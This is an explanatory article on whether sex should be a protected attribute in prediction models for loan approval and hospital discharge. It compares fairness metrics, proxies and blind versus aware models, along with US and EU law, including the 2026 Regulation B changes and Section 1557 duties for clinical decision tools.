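# Should Gender Be a Protected Attribute in Every Decision? Loans and Hospital Discharge Compared

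## What does it mean to treat an attribute as protected?

A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as sex or race, that a law or policy restricts as a basis for unequal treatment in a given kind of decision. The term comes from anti-discrimination law. Researchers who study fairness in machine learning and makers of software for testing prediction models have since adopted it, but they do not all mean the same thing by it.

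Loans and hospital discharges show how far the meanings can differ. A bank deciding whether to approve a loan may use a model that estimates from income, debts and payment history how likely the applicant is to repay. A hospital deciding whether a patient can safely go home may use a model that estimates the risk of a relapse or an emergency return from the diagnosis, test results and the patient's age. Either model could also include the person's sex. Under the credit rules in the US Code of Federal Regulations (2017), however, a creditor "shall not consider" sex in any aspect of a credit transaction, apart from exceptions in other law. Doctors, by contrast, routinely use a patient's sex to interpret tests and estimate risk. The chapter *Fairness* in the textbook *Machine Learning in Production* draws much the same contrast between a mortgage approval and a diagnosis. Some conditions, such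 as breast cancer, are far more common in one sex, and the chapter concludes that whether the use of an attribute is justified is "domain specific".

### Four meanings of "protected"

Someone who calls sex a protected attribute may have any of four rules in mind:

1. The organisation may not collect it. The application form has no box for sex.
2. The decision-maker may not use it as an input. The organisation may hold the information, but the loan officer or the model works without it.
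3. The organisation must compare outcomes across its groups, for example the approval rates of women and men.
4. The organisation must justify any use it makes of the attribute.

US lending combines these rules differently for different loans. No lender may base a credit decision on sex, but a separate regulation generally requires mortgage lenders to collect and report applicants' sex, according to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator of consumer finance. *Awareness in Practice* (Bogen, Rieke and Ahmed, 2019), which compares data collection in credit, employment and health care, found that other consumer lenders, such as credit card issuers, largely may not ask. There is an exception for lenders that want to test themselves for discrimination.

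The argument for the ban on collection is serious. The Federal Reserve Board, which wrote the credit rules at the time, considered lifting the ban twice in the 1990s and decided in 2003 to keep it. The Board feared that lenders would use the data to discriminate, and it expected voluntary records to be too patchy to compare lenders. Supporters of collection answered that mortgage lenders had recorded the same data for years without the predicted harm.

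The ban makes the law harder to enforce. In 2013 the CFPB and the Department of Justice found that Ally Financial, a car lender, had overcharged more than 230,000 minority borrowers. No record showed who those borrowers were, so the CFPB estimated customers' race from their surnames and addresses, and some of the compensation cheques went to white customers. The same difficulty arises with sex. An auditor who wants to know whether a lender turns down too many women has to know which applicants are women, but the law may keep that information from the lender's model. Bogen and colleagues argue only that measurement is often a precondition for improvement. They do not claim that collecting the data made lending fairer, which their case studies cannot prove.

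A hospital, by contrast, records a patient's sex at admission and its doctors use it, so neither a ban on collection nor a ban on input applies. The other two rules still make sense. The hospital can compare how often women and men return as emergencies after discharge, and it can require a medical reason before a formula gives a man and a woman with identical test results different risks. Race and ethnicity sometimes get stricter handling. When patients have not reported them, US health plans estimate them to find gaps in outcomes between groups. Experts advise keeping these estimates out of individual medical records and using them only for aggregate statistics.

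### Sex and gender

Sex is the biological category on a person's records, and gender is a person's social role and identity. Laws and datasets often use the two words interchangeably. *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research* (Simson, Fabris and Kern, 2024) tabulates the attributes that eight sets of human rights and anti-discrimination rules protect. Seven list sex, and the eighth, the human rights declaration of the South-East Asian bloc ASEAN, lists gender instead. Of those seven, US lending rules also list gender identity, and EU hiring rules also list gender and gender reassignment.

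Datasets can also blur the distinction between sex and gender. *The Ethics of Training and Interpreting Logistic Regression Models* (2023), a teaching note from the machine-learning course CS181, contains a loan model whose "gender" variable takes the values male and female, and points out the mismatch. In some real records, the variable reflects neither biology nor identity. For example, when a US mortgage applicant declines to state their sex, the lender may guess it from the applicant's appearance and surname. Such a guess is somewhat useful for detecting discrimination, because a prejudiced loan officer reacts to the same appearance. But it would be a poor basis for reading a blood test, since the doctor needs to know about the patient's body.

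### Blind models, aware models and proxies

A blind model is a prediction model that does not receive the protected attribute as an input, and an aware model is one that does. An outsider can test for the difference by switching the attribute in a person's data, leaving everything else alone, and looking for a change in the prediction. If f is the model, x the person's data and A the attribute, a blind model satisfies

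f(x[A←0]) = f(x[A←1]) for every x,

and a single counterexample proves that the model uses the attribute. The CS181 loan model fails this test. Its log-odds of approval are −1 + 3 × gender + 1.5 × income + 1.75 × loan amount, with gender equal to 1 for women and 0 for men. Switching an applicant from male to female multiplies the odds of approval by e³, or about 20.

Passing the test proves only a limited amount, because a model can still use proxies, which are permitted variables that carry information about a protected attribute. *Bias Mitigation Methods for Binary Classification Decision-Making Systems* (Waller, Rodrigues and Cocarascu, 2023) gives an example from insurance, where a customer's address and smoking status may both correlate strongly with race. Proxies that are weak individually can be strong together. The textbook chapter *Classification* gives the example of visits to Pinterest,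 which had a small correlation with being female in the United States. One visit is almost worthless as evidence of a person's gender, but a browsing history with many clues of that size can identify it fairly reliably. A model that loses the attribute but keeps enough proxies will learn nearly the same function as before. Some medical data reveal gender on their own. Software can predict it from a photograph of the retina with very high accuracy, so a hospital that removed gender from a model's inputs but supplied eye scans would hide very little.

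Amazon trained a recruitment model on ten years of CVs, mostly from men. According to Morse, Teodorescu and colleagues (2020), in *A Framework for Fairer Machine Learning in Organizations*, the model learned to mark down graduates of women's colleges and members of women's clubs. They conclude that leaving out a protected attribute is adequate only with strong evidence that no other input correlates with it, which is "seldom, if ever, true".

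CS181 suggests a way to audit a blind lending model whose workings are secret. The auditor collects the model's decisions, adds the applicants' gender, and fits a second, simpler model to predict those decisions from gender, income and loan amount. A large coefficient on gender is a warning sign, but it needs careful interpretation. If the lending model receives only income and loan amount, it must treat a man and a woman who match on both identically, so the coefficient can only reflect some pattern in those two inputs that the simpler model fails to capture. A comparison of approval rates for women and men, which CS181 also recommends, is easier to interpret.

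The law also distinguishes between using an attribute and producing unequal results. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected attribute, as when a bank refuses a woman a mortgage because she is a woman. Disparate impact means that a neutral rule burdens one protected group more than another without adequate justification. For example, a lender that makes no home loans below $60,000 treats everyone the same, but may exclude more applicants from a group with lower incomes. Withholding the protected attribute from a model removes the most direct form of disparate treatment but does not by itself address disparate impact.

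The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, describes a CFPB rule, effective July 21, 2026, under which the main US federal law against credit discrimination no longer covers disparate impact. The rule keeps the ban on using sex as an input but removes one of the strongest reasons for a lender to compare outcomes.

### Three fairness metrics

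Researchers have proposed dozens of measures for comparing outcomes between groups, and three matter most here. In the formulas below, A is the applicant's group, and a and b stand for any two groups, such as women and men. Y is 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 if not. Ŷ is 1 if the lender approves the loan, and R is the model's score, an estimate of the probability of repayment.

Demographic parity holds when each group receives the favourable decision at the same rate:

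P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b)

The lender must approve the same share of female applicants as of male applicants.

Equalized odds holds when the true positive rate and the false positive rate are the same in each group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = b), for y = 1 and y = 0

Among applicants who would repay, the lender must approve women and men at the same rate, and likewise among applicants who would default.

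Calibration within groups holds when, among people with the same score, the outcome occurs equally often in each group and as often as the score indicates:

P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = a) = r, for every score r and every group a

If the lender's model gives some applicants a score of 0.9, nine in ten of the women and nine in ten of the men with that score must repay.

Suppose that 100 women and 100 men apply for loans, and that 80 of the women and 60 of the men would repay. A group's base rate is the share of its members for whom the predicted outcome occurs, here 80% for women and 60% for men. If the lender approves 90% of those who would repay and 20% of those who would default in both groups, it satisfies equalized odds. But it approves 76 women and 62 men, which violates demographic parity. When base rates differ, a useful model generally cannot satisfy all three metrics at once.

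The ratio of the two approval rates is 0.82, which would narrowly pass the four-fifths rule common in US employment cases, where the minimum is 0.8. *AI Fairness 360* (Bellamy, Dey and colleagues, 2018) presents an IBM software toolkit that computes this kind of ratio and calls it "disparate impact". The name overstates what the ratio measures, because the calculation does not consider whether the lender had an adequate justification.

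Many credit models predict default instead of repayment, which makes default the "positive" outcome and reverses the meaning of a false positive. Demographic parity requires only the decisions and the applicants' groups, but equalized odds also requires knowing whether the people the lender refused would have repaid, which a lender seldom finds out. All three formulas contain A, so a lender that is not allowed to collect or estimate sex cannot calculate any of them for women and men.

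### How researchers define a protected attribute

Fairness researchers disagree about whether the decision or a fixed list determines which attributes are protected. Bellamy and colleagues define a protected attribute as one that divides a population into groups that should benefit equally, and they write that such attributes are "not universal, but are application specific". Users of their toolkit therefore declare the protected attributes for each dataset, such as those on German credit applicants and American medical spending.

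*Fairness in Machine Learning*, from another open-source toolkit, Fairlearn, uses the term "sensitive features" because the toolkit's developers consider "protected attribute" too closely tied to anti-discrimination law for the range of settings they have in mind. It adds that including a sensitive feature in a model may sometimes be better than leaving it out. Fairlearn takes sensitive features as a separate argument, so a user can compare results for women and men whether or not sex was an input to the model.

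Morse and colleagues, by contrast, say that a legally protected feature "should never be used as a predictor in the model". Their list of such features includes race, gender, age, disability and marital status. They advise either caution or exclusion for other inputs whose correlation with a listed feature is above roughly 0.5. The framework is for organisations in general, with hiring as its running example. It suits a lender about as well, but it does not suit a hospital. A discharge model would be bad without age or disability, and the correlation rule could also remove a patient's height. Morse and colleagues also allow that health data may count as protected. If a hospital applied this literally, its model would have almost nothing to predict from.

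This overreach probably comes from researchers applying a list from lending law to fields its drafters never considered. Waller and colleagues observe that researchers often generalise from the features in two US statutes, on credit and on housing, although protected attributes are "specific to the context and application".

Researchers can take a list of protected attributes from the law without proposing to ban the use of every attribute on it. Simson and colleagues used their list to find out which groups fairness research neglects, comparing it with 142 publications and 36 datasets. None of the datasets recorded religion. Three recorded disability or health conditions, but no publication used these as protected attributes. A few publications treated characteristics as protected that appear in none of the legal sources, including body-mass index and alcohol consumption, which a doctor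 would want to know before discharging a patient. Researchers' choice of protected attributes seems to depend a good deal on what the available data contain.

One advantage of the fixed list is that a lender cannot escape it by showing that sex predicts repayment. An application-specific definition loses this advantage and needs another test of which attributes to protect in each application. Bellamy and colleagues propose equal benefit, which is easy enough to apply to loans because every applicant wants one. It is much harder to apply to hospital discharge, because a patient who goes home too early does not benefit from the decision.

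## What does the law say about gender in lending and in hospital care?

Both the United States and the European Union prohibit lenders and hospitals from discriminating by sex. A lender may not let an applicant's sex influence its decision, even if sex would help to predict repayment. A hospital may use a patient's sex for medical reasons, but US regulations require it to guard against discrimination when a decision tool uses that information.

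### Why US lenders may not use sex

In 1972 the National Commission on Consumer Finance, which Congress set up to study the credit market, heard evidence that single women had more trouble borrowing than single men. Women who married often had to reapply for accounts in their husbands' names. Lenders also discounted a working wife's income because they expected her to have children and leave her job. Some mortgage lenders wanted a doctor's letter about her fertility or birth control before counting her salary.

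Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) in 1974. Democracy Forward, a legal organisation that represents opponents of the recent changes to the credit rules, describes it as the first law against lending discrimination based on sex or marital status. The original Act covered only those two characteristics, but Congress added race, colour, religion, national origin, age and income from public assistance in 1976, according to the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026). A Senate report that year said lenders should not refuse an applicant because of "characteristics that have nothing to do with his or her creditworthiness".

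On its own, that explanation would allow a lender to use sex if its records showed that women repaid more reliably than men. Regulation B, the federal rules that implement the Act, forbids this, because its ban on considering sex applies whether or not sex predicts repayment. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a lender also may not hold it against applicants if they decline to state their sex. Regulation B also forbids lenders to use aggregate statistics about how likely a group is to have children and lose income as a result. The drafters evidently had the treatment of wives' salaries in mind, and the ban applies even if the statistics are accurate.

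A lender may request any information unless an exception applies, according to the CFPB. One exception is that, for most loans other than mortgages, the lender may not ask about an applicant's sex. An application form may ask for a title such as Ms. or Mr. only if it states that the answer is optional.

Section 1071 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform law, requires lenders to collect data on credit applications from small businesses, including whether women own the businesses. KPMG (2026) reports that the CFPB has narrowed the rule implementing this requirement. The CFPB says lenders must comply from January 1, 2028.

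### Why age gets a different rule

ECOA prohibits discrimination by age as well as sex, but it lets a credit-scoring system use age as a predictor if the system is "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound". To meet that standard, the lender must build the system from data on borrowers who did and did not repay, validate it by accepted statistical methods, and revalidate it periodically.

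The permission does not allow a scoring system to assign a negative value to the age of an elderly applicant, which Regulation B defines as someone aged 62 or over. If a lender gives 10 points to applicants in their twenties and 25 to those in their forties, its most favoured group, it must give a 70-year-old at least 25, regardless of its data on that age group.

A loan officer who decides by judgement, without a scoring system, has less freedom to consider age. The officer may use it only to assess something else that matters to repayment, such as how soon the applicant will retire and how much income they will have then.

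The Act itself allows statistical evidence to justify the use of age but not sex, so Congress had considered whether such evidence could justify using a protected attribute. One plausible reason for the distinction is that almost everyone passes through each age band, so a borrower who loses points for being young can expect to gain them later, whereas a woman who loses points for her sex cannot. Whatever the reason, US credit law does not treat all protected attributes alike, even within a single decision.

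### The rule of April 2026

Until July 2026 Regulation B also recognised an "effects test", which applied disparate impact to credit and required no proof that the lender meant to discriminate. For example, if a lender's model marked down part-time workers, a group that contains more women than men, a woman could challenge the practice by showing that it disproportionately harmed women. The lender then had to show a legitimate business need, and it could still lose if another method would have met that need about as well with a smaller gap between women and men.

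The CFPB's final rule of April 22, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), removed this test effective July 21. Regulation B now states that the Act does not provide for it. A neutral criterion breaks the rules only if it serves as a proxy "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people with a protected characteristic (quoted by NCLC).

The intent requirement matters a great deal for machine learning because a model trained only to predict default may pick up proxies for sex without any employee intending or knowing it. The old test could cover such a model, but the new wording mostly does not. A lender that discovered a proxy for sex and kept it to exclude women would still be liable.

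The rule also narrows a ban on discouraging people from applying, so a lender can aim its advertising at women without being liable for discouraging men. It restricts special purpose credit programs, which lend to a disadvantaged group on easier terms and are exempt from ECOA's general ban on discrimination. An example is a bank's loan fund for women starting businesses. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026), a law firm's guide for lenders, explains that for-profit lenders may no longer select participants by race, colour, national origin or sex. They may still select by age, religion or marital status, but must document that each participant would otherwise get no credit or worse terms. The rule leaves programs run by nonprofits and governments largely unchanged.

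The CFPB then withdrew its 2020 guidance on how to design such schemes, as Law360's *CFPB Scraps 'Outdated' Credit Access Program Guidelines* reports.

Disparate impact claims are still possible under other US laws. Mortgage applicants can bring them under the Fair Housing Act, because the Supreme Court upheld them in 2015. NCLC lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among the states with strong laws of their own, and Maryland added protection against discriminatory effects to its fair housing law in May 2026. For a car loan or a credit card, protection now depends heavily on where the borrower lives.

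In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using disparate impact. The housing department proposed repealing its disparate impact regulation in January 2026, and the Federal Trade Commission has also ended enforcement, according to *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026).

Lenders may still compare outcomes for women and men. Husch Blackwell notes that the CFPB accepted this in reply to industry comments, and the firm advises lenders to keep making these comparisons because legal risks remain. Outside the mortgage market, most lenders would have to estimate sex, for instance from first names.

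### The arguments over disparate impact

The CFPB bases its case on the wording of ECOA. The Supreme Court has allowed disparate-impact claims under the laws on housing and on age discrimination in employment, both of which contain phrases about effects. The employment law covers practices that "otherwise adversely affect" a worker's status. ECOA has no such phrase. It bans discrimination "on the basis of" sex and other characteristics, which the CFPB takes to refer to the lender's reasons.

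Opponents reply that the phrase can also refer to effects. They rely on *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), in which the Supreme Court ruled against an employer whose diploma and test requirements excluded Black workers without measuring ability to do the job. The National Fair Housing Alliance, a nonprofit that campaigns against housing discrimination, points out that the Court used the words "on the basis of" in its opinion. This argument is weak because the words come from the Court's summary of what Congress wanted, while the employment statute itself says "because of" and also contains the phrase about adverse effects. NCLC goes further and wrongly claims that *Griggs* interpreted the same language that ECOA contains.

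The opponents' historical evidence is better. The Senate report on the 1976 amendments cited *Griggs*, and the Federal Reserve Board wrote the effects test into Regulation B the following year. Eight federal bodies endorsed disparate-impact claims in a joint statement in 1994. Congress considered bills in 1995 and 1997 that would have limited ECOA to intentional discrimination and passed neither, though this is weak evidence because most bills fail. The Board's interpretation is stronger evidence because it dates from the time of the amendments and stood for almost fifty years. The Supreme Court held in *Loper Bright* (2024) that judges must interpret statutes for themselves, but they may still give weight to an agency's reading that is this old and consistent, and have less reason to give weight to one from 2026.

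When the Supreme Court approved disparate-impact claims in housing, however, it noted that every federal appeals court to consider the question had accepted them before Congress amended the housing law. Credit has no comparable record of rulings. According to Husch Blackwell, one appeals court has assumed that ECOA allows such claims without deciding the point, and earlier decisions in another support looking at effects. The appeals court in Washington, D.C., which would hear any appeal in the main lawsuit against the rule, has expressly left the question open, remarking that ECOA lacks the phrase about adverse effects.

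The CFPB has the stronger case on the text, although its opponents have the better argument on the history. The present Supreme Court usually starts with the text, so the CFPB will probably win this point if the case reaches the Court. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), a law-firm blog, makes a similar prediction.

On policy, the National Fair Housing Alliance argues that models trained on past lending can carry old discrimination into new decisions, and that the effects test gave lenders a reason to look for it. According to the Alliance's complaint, the CFPB acknowledges that the amendments are likely to increase credit discrimination. The CFPB answers that it did not need to weigh the Act's purpose because the meaning of the text settles the matter. That may be enough for a court, but it does not show that borrowers will be better off.

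The legal dispute over special purpose credit programs is narrower. ECOA exempts a for-profit lender's program only if it meets standards that the CFPB sets, so the agency clearly has some power to restrict these programs. Opponents contend that the new conditions prevent lenders from using an exemption that Congress gave them. This argument is more convincing for sex and race, which the rule excludes outright, than for characteristics that lenders can still use with more paperwork. Supporters of a strict ban on using sex can reasonably welcome the change, because it applies the ban to men and women alike. But Congress allowed exceptions so that the ban would not stop lenders from helping the people it was meant to protect.

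### The lawsuits

The National Fair Housing Alliance filed *National Fair Housing Alliance v. CFPB* in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. on May 27, 2026. Its co-plaintiffs are Rise Economy, a California nonprofit, and BLDS and SolasAI, two companies that help lenders test for discrimination. The plaintiffs want the court to set the rule aside. Besides their arguments about ECOA, they say that the CFPB did not properly analyse costs and benefits and allowed only 32 days for comments, a period that included Thanksgiving. They also dispute the authority of the CFPB's acting director, Russell Vought. The CFPB received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposing the rule, and adopted it largely as proposed.

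The plaintiffs did not ask for a preliminary injunction, so the rule took effect on schedule. Judge Beryl Howell will decide the case without a trial, mainly on the CFPB's record of how it made the rule. According to Consumer Finance Monitor, the plaintiffs' motion for summary judgment was due on September 29 and the CFPB's response and cross-motion on November 10. The plaintiffs' next brief is due on December 22, and the CFPB's final brief on January 12, 2027. A ruling is therefore unlikely before 2027, and the losing side will probably appeal.

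The plaintiffs must first show that the rule harms them. Mayer Brown (2026), another law firm, says this is a likely obstacle because an organisation must prove that a rule directly interferes with its core activities. The two companies may find this easier than the nonprofits, because they say lenders have already cut back on their services.

A second lawsuit, filed in Massachusetts on October 29, challenges the same three parts of the rule. The plaintiffs are the National Urban League, a civil rights organisation, and an association of community development corporations (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). If the two courts disagree, a Supreme Court case would become more likely because the appeals would go to different circuits.

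### Sex as a protected attribute in US hospitals

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, bans discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. The ban covers nearly every hospital because almost all of them treat patients on Medicare or Medicaid. eCFR's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024) contains the detailed regulations, which the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued in May 2024.

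The general ban in section 92.101 is about as broad as ECOA's. Under section 92.206, which covers equal access for women and men, a hospital may not refuse or limit a service because of a patient's sex, or treat patients differently by sex in a way that causes anyone more than minimal harm. It may decline a service that it reasonably judges "not clinically appropriate" for a particular person, as long as the judgement is not a cover for bias.

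These provisions restrict harmful differences in treatment, but they still let doctors consider sex. If a test result signals more danger in women than in men, a hospital can keep a woman for another night and send home a man with the same result. If the distinction is medically sound, it harms neither patient. The hospital would break the rule if it sent women home early because staff took their symptoms less seriously.

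Section 92.210 applies the ban to "patient care decision support tools". The definition covers any tool, automated or not, that a hospital uses to support clinical decisions, so a paper checklist for discharge counts as much as a machine-learning model. The section has three parts:

- The hospital must not discriminate through its use of such tools.
- It must make reasonable efforts to identify tools with inputs that measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability.
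- For each tool it identifies, it must make reasonable efforts to mitigate the risk of discrimination.

The duties to identify and mitigate have applied since May 1, 2025. Under these duties, sex is an input that needs attention, whereas under Regulation B a lender must leave it out. A hospital that finds sex in its discharge model could compare the model's errors for women and men, ask the developer why the variable is there, or tell doctors when to distrust the result. It could also remove the variable, but the duties do not require that.

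HHS's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs and Activities* (2024), which contains the published rule and the department's explanation, replaced the draft's "clinical algorithms" with a broader term after consultation. It also specified that hospitals must take reasonable steps once they become aware that a tool might discriminate. In judging whether a hospital has done enough, HHS considers its size and resources, whether it used the tool as the developer intended, what the developer disclosed, and whether the hospital has a process for evaluating tools. HHS regards race as a highly suspect input but says age more often has a clinical justification supported by evidence. By the same reasoning, sex will often be acceptable in a medical model, but the hospital needs a better reason for using it than that the developer included it.

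The duty to identify tools is oddly limited because it depends on their inputs. A discharge model that uses sex triggers the duty, but one that omits sex does not, even if it underestimates women's risk more badly. The general ban still applies to the model that omits sex, but the hospital has no specific duty to look for the problem. A hospital could therefore reduce its paperwork by dropping sex from the model, even if this made the predictions worse.

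Some uses of sex remain unlawful in a hospital. Section 92.208 forbids a hospital to consider sex when it applies a rule about marital or family status to decide who gets access to care. Discharge often depends on whether someone at home can look after the patient, and a planner might assume that a wife will nurse her husband but that a husband will not nurse his wife. A discharge policy based on that assumption would probably violate the section, but the hospital can ask who is at home.

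The regulations may not last, since HHS had already issued versions in 2016 and 2020, each under a different administration. The 2024 version extends the ban on sex discrimination to gender identity, but in October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi set those parts aside in a case that Tennessee and other states brought. The online code still includes them because it does not show court rulings. The ruling did not concern section 92.210, which was unchanged in the code on July 16, 2026.

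### *Skrmetti* and references to sex in medicine

In *United States v. Skrmetti* (2025), the Supreme Court considered a Tennessee law that banned doctors from giving minors puberty blockers or hormones to treat gender dysphoria, the distress that can arise when a person's gender identity does not match their sex. Under the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, a state that classifies people by sex must show that the classification substantially serves an important purpose. Most other laws need only a rational basis.

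The challengers argued that the ban did classify by sex, because a doctor could give a boy testosterone to develop a typically male body but could not give it to a girl for the same purpose. The Court rejected this argument six to three. It held that the law classified patients by age and by the medical purpose of the drug, since no minor of either sex could receive the drugs for gender dysphoria. The majority said that a law does not face the stricter test merely because it refers to sex, and thought that applying the test on that basis would be especially unsuitable in medicine, where some treatments are closely tied to a patient's sex. Justice Sotomayor, in dissent, answered that the Tennessee law classifies by sex because a doctor cannot apply it without knowing the patient's sex.

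The decision gives hospitals limited support for using sex. A discharge model that uses sex can give a man and a woman with otherwise identical records different risk estimates. That is more than a reference to sex, and it looks more like a classification than the Tennessee law did on the majority's reading. A public hospital might therefore have to meet the stricter test, which it could do with good evidence that the distinction protects patients. This constitutional test does not apply to private hospitals. *Skrmetti* did not interpret Section 1557, so the duties in section 92.210 still stand.

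### Europe: one directive for both settings

US law regulates loans and hospitals through separate statutes. The European Union covers both with one law, Directive 2004/113, which requires equal treatment of men and women in access to goods and services. It applies to public and private providers, and EU countries must write it into national law.

The Directive bans direct discrimination, which means treating someone less favourably because of sex than another person "in a comparable situation". It also bans indirect discrimination, the European counterpart of disparate impact, so a European borrower can still bring the kind of claim that the CFPB has removed from Regulation B. If the borrower presents facts that suggest discrimination, the lender must prove there was none, which helps the borrower when the lender's model is secret.

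The difference between lending and medicine comes from the words "comparable situation". Recital 12, in the Directive's introduction, states that differences in healthcare that result from physical differences between men and women are not discrimination, because the situations are not comparable. A doctor who interprets a blood test differently for a woman needs no exemption from the ban, because the ban does not apply. A lender cannot use the same argument, because a man and a woman with the same income and debts are in comparable situations when they ask for a loan.

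Suppose a hospital's data show that men return as emergencies more often than women with the same diagnosis and test results. The cause might be physical, or men might be more likely to live alone or to stop taking their medicine. The recital clearly covers a physical cause but leaves open whether it covers the others. A prediction model gives the same output in either case, so a hospital that wants to rely on the recital needs medical evidence about the cause as well as evidence that the prediction is accurate.

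A Finnish case shows how strictly the ban can apply to credit scoring. In 2015 a man in his thirties applied to the lender Svea Ekonomi for credit to buy building materials online. The company scored applicants by sex, first language, age and place of residence, using statistics on how often people with each characteristic defaulted. It turned him down without checking his income, although he had no record of missed payments. He would have got the credit if he had been a woman, or if his first language had been Swedish instead of Finnish.

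Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal ruled in March 2018 that this was discrimination. It accepted that a lender has good reason, and a legal duty, to check whether customers can repay. But the company had judged the man by the payment records of other people who shared his characteristics. The tribunal prohibited the practice and threatened to fine the company €100,000 if it continued. The decision applied Finnish equality law, which covers language and age as well as sex, and it does not bind courts in other countries.

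Svea Ekonomi's statistics may well have been accurate, and the tribunal did not need to find otherwise. Its objection could, however, apply to every scoring model, since even one that uses only income and debts judges an applicant partly by how similar people behaved. This case was different because the company relied on characteristics protected by law and on hardly anything about the applicant's own finances. The ruling also helped a man at the expense of women, who had received higher scores under the old system.

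The EU's AI Act adds duties for lenders without changing the ban. It classifies AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness or set their credit scores as high-risk, except those that detect fraud. Developers of such systems will have to examine their training data for bias, document how the system works and allow for human oversight. Lenders will have to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before using it. An amendment has postponed these duties from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, as *The National Law Review* reported in July 2026 in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force".

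The same list of high-risk systems includes emergency patient triage but not hospital discharge. A discharge model may still count as high-risk if it is a medical device that needs outside assessment.

European lenders also have more freedom than most American ones to collect the data for an audit. The EU's data protection law gives special protection to information on health, ethnicity and religion, but not sex. A lender can hold data on applicants' sex under the ordinary rules for personal data, as long as it has a lawful reason and keeps the data out of the credit decision.

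### What each regime allows

| Setting | Collecting sex | Using sex in the decision | Auditing results by sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| US mortgages | Generally required | No | Possible with the collected data; disparate-impact claims remain under the Fair Housing Act |
| Other US consumer loans | Mostly forbidden, except for self-tests | No | Allowed, but lenders usually have to estimate sex |
| US hospitals | Yes, routine | Yes, for clinical reasons; hospitals must make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use it and mitigate the risk of discrimination | Allowed, and one way to meet the duty to mitigate |
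| EU loans | Yes, under ordinary data protection rules | No | Allowed; AI Act duties on bias start December 2, 2027 |
| EU hospitals | Yes, routine | Yes, where physical differences are the reason | Allowed; the Directive does not require it |

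## What happens to women when a credit model cannot use gender?

In several of the markets researchers have studied, women repay loans more reliably than men, even when their applications look alike. A model that is blind to gender cannot account for this difference directly, so it tends to overestimate women's risk. Some women then pay more than their risk warrants, and others who meet the lender's standard do not get a loan. The best evidence, from a US online lender, suggests that the effect is small. Where women are the riskier group, a blind model helps them instead.

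### How a blind model overestimates women's risk

Suppose that 1,000 people with identical files apply for a loan. A quarter of them are women. Among the women 8% would default, and among the men 12%. The lender approves anyone whose estimated risk is below 10%. A blind model cannot tell the applicants apart, so it gives everyone the average:

0.25 × 8% + 0.75 × 12% = 11%

The lender refuses all 1,000 applicants, including 250 women whose risk is within its limit. Of those women, 230 would have repaid. A gender-aware model would estimate a default risk of 8% for the women and 12% for the men, so the lender would approve the women and refuse the men. The gender-blind model also fails calibration within groups, because only 8% of the women with a score of 11% would default.

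The outcome depends on the share of women and on the cut-off. If three-quarters of the applicants were women, the average risk would be 9%, and a lender with a blind model would approve everyone, including men whose risk exceeds the cut-off. If a quarter were women, the average would be 11%, and the lender would still approve everyone if the cut-off were 11.5%. An aware model would then reject the men without approving any more women. Women could still lose from the blind model, because a lender that sets interest rates by risk would charge them for a risk of 11% rather than their own 8%.

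Women and men with the same file can differ in risk because the file omits things a lender cannot observe, such as whether applicants intend to repay or how well they would cope with a setback. If gender correlates with these things, it carries information that the file lacks, as Andreeva and Matuszyk (2019) explain in *The law of equal opportunities or unintended consequences?*

Andreeva and Matuszyk studied about 79,000 car loans that a European bank made between 2003 and 2009, 27% of them to women. Of the women, 1.30% missed two monthly payments in a row, compared with 1.82% of the men. In the standard credit-scoring model they built from these records, a woman's odds of default were about 37% lower than a man's, with everything else in the model equal.

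Removing gender hardly affected the model's overall accuracy, but it changed who would get credit. Andreeva and Matuszyk looked at unmarried applicants because husbands usually apply on behalf of married couples. If the bank refused 60% of these applicants, it would turn down 54% of the women and 65% of the men without gender in the model, compared with 45% of the women and 71% of the men with gender included. The direction of this result is more reliable than its size, because everyone in the data had already received a loan and a real bank would be unlikely to refuse 60% of a group in which so few default.

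### Evidence from a US online lender

In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025, revised 2026), Coots, Bartlett and colleagues audited a large US platform that approves and prices personal loans without human involvement. They had the repayment records of 79,251 three-year loans from 2019 and all the variables in the platform's risk model. The platform had estimated borrowers' gender from their first names but could not do so for 17%.

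The audit compared the lender's return on each group, a test that goes back to the economist Gary Becker. If a lender matches interest rates to borrowers' risk, it should earn about the same return on every group, because riskier borrowers pay higher rates that make up for their defaults. A higher return on one group suggests that the lender charged its members too much for their risk.

The lender earned 9.1% a year on loans to women and 8.3% on loans to men. Women and men paid almost the same average interest rate (19.6% and 19.7%), although women defaulted less often (10.5%, compared with 11.8% of men).

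Coots and colleagues tested other explanations for the gap. The lender wanted higher returns on riskier loans, but its profit targets were higher for men, who were the riskier group, so this policy should have made loans to men more profitable. Men might also have been better at turning down poor offers. The researchers therefore estimated the returns if every approved applicant had accepted the loan they first requested, and the gap remained.

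The risk model is a more likely cause. The lender withheld its risk scores, so Coots and colleagues trained their own blind model on the same variables. Its risk estimates were accurate for men but slightly too high for women. Women also defaulted slightly less often than men who paid the same interest rate, which is consistent with the lender's model overestimating women's risk too.

The researchers then trained an aware model, with estimated race and gender as additional inputs, and its estimates were accurate for every group. They simulated how approvals and prices would change if the lender used it:

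| Applicants | Change in approval rate (percentage points) | Change in average interest rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Women | +1.5 | About 0 |
| Men | −0.5 | +0.3 |
| Black applicants | −3 | +0.8 |
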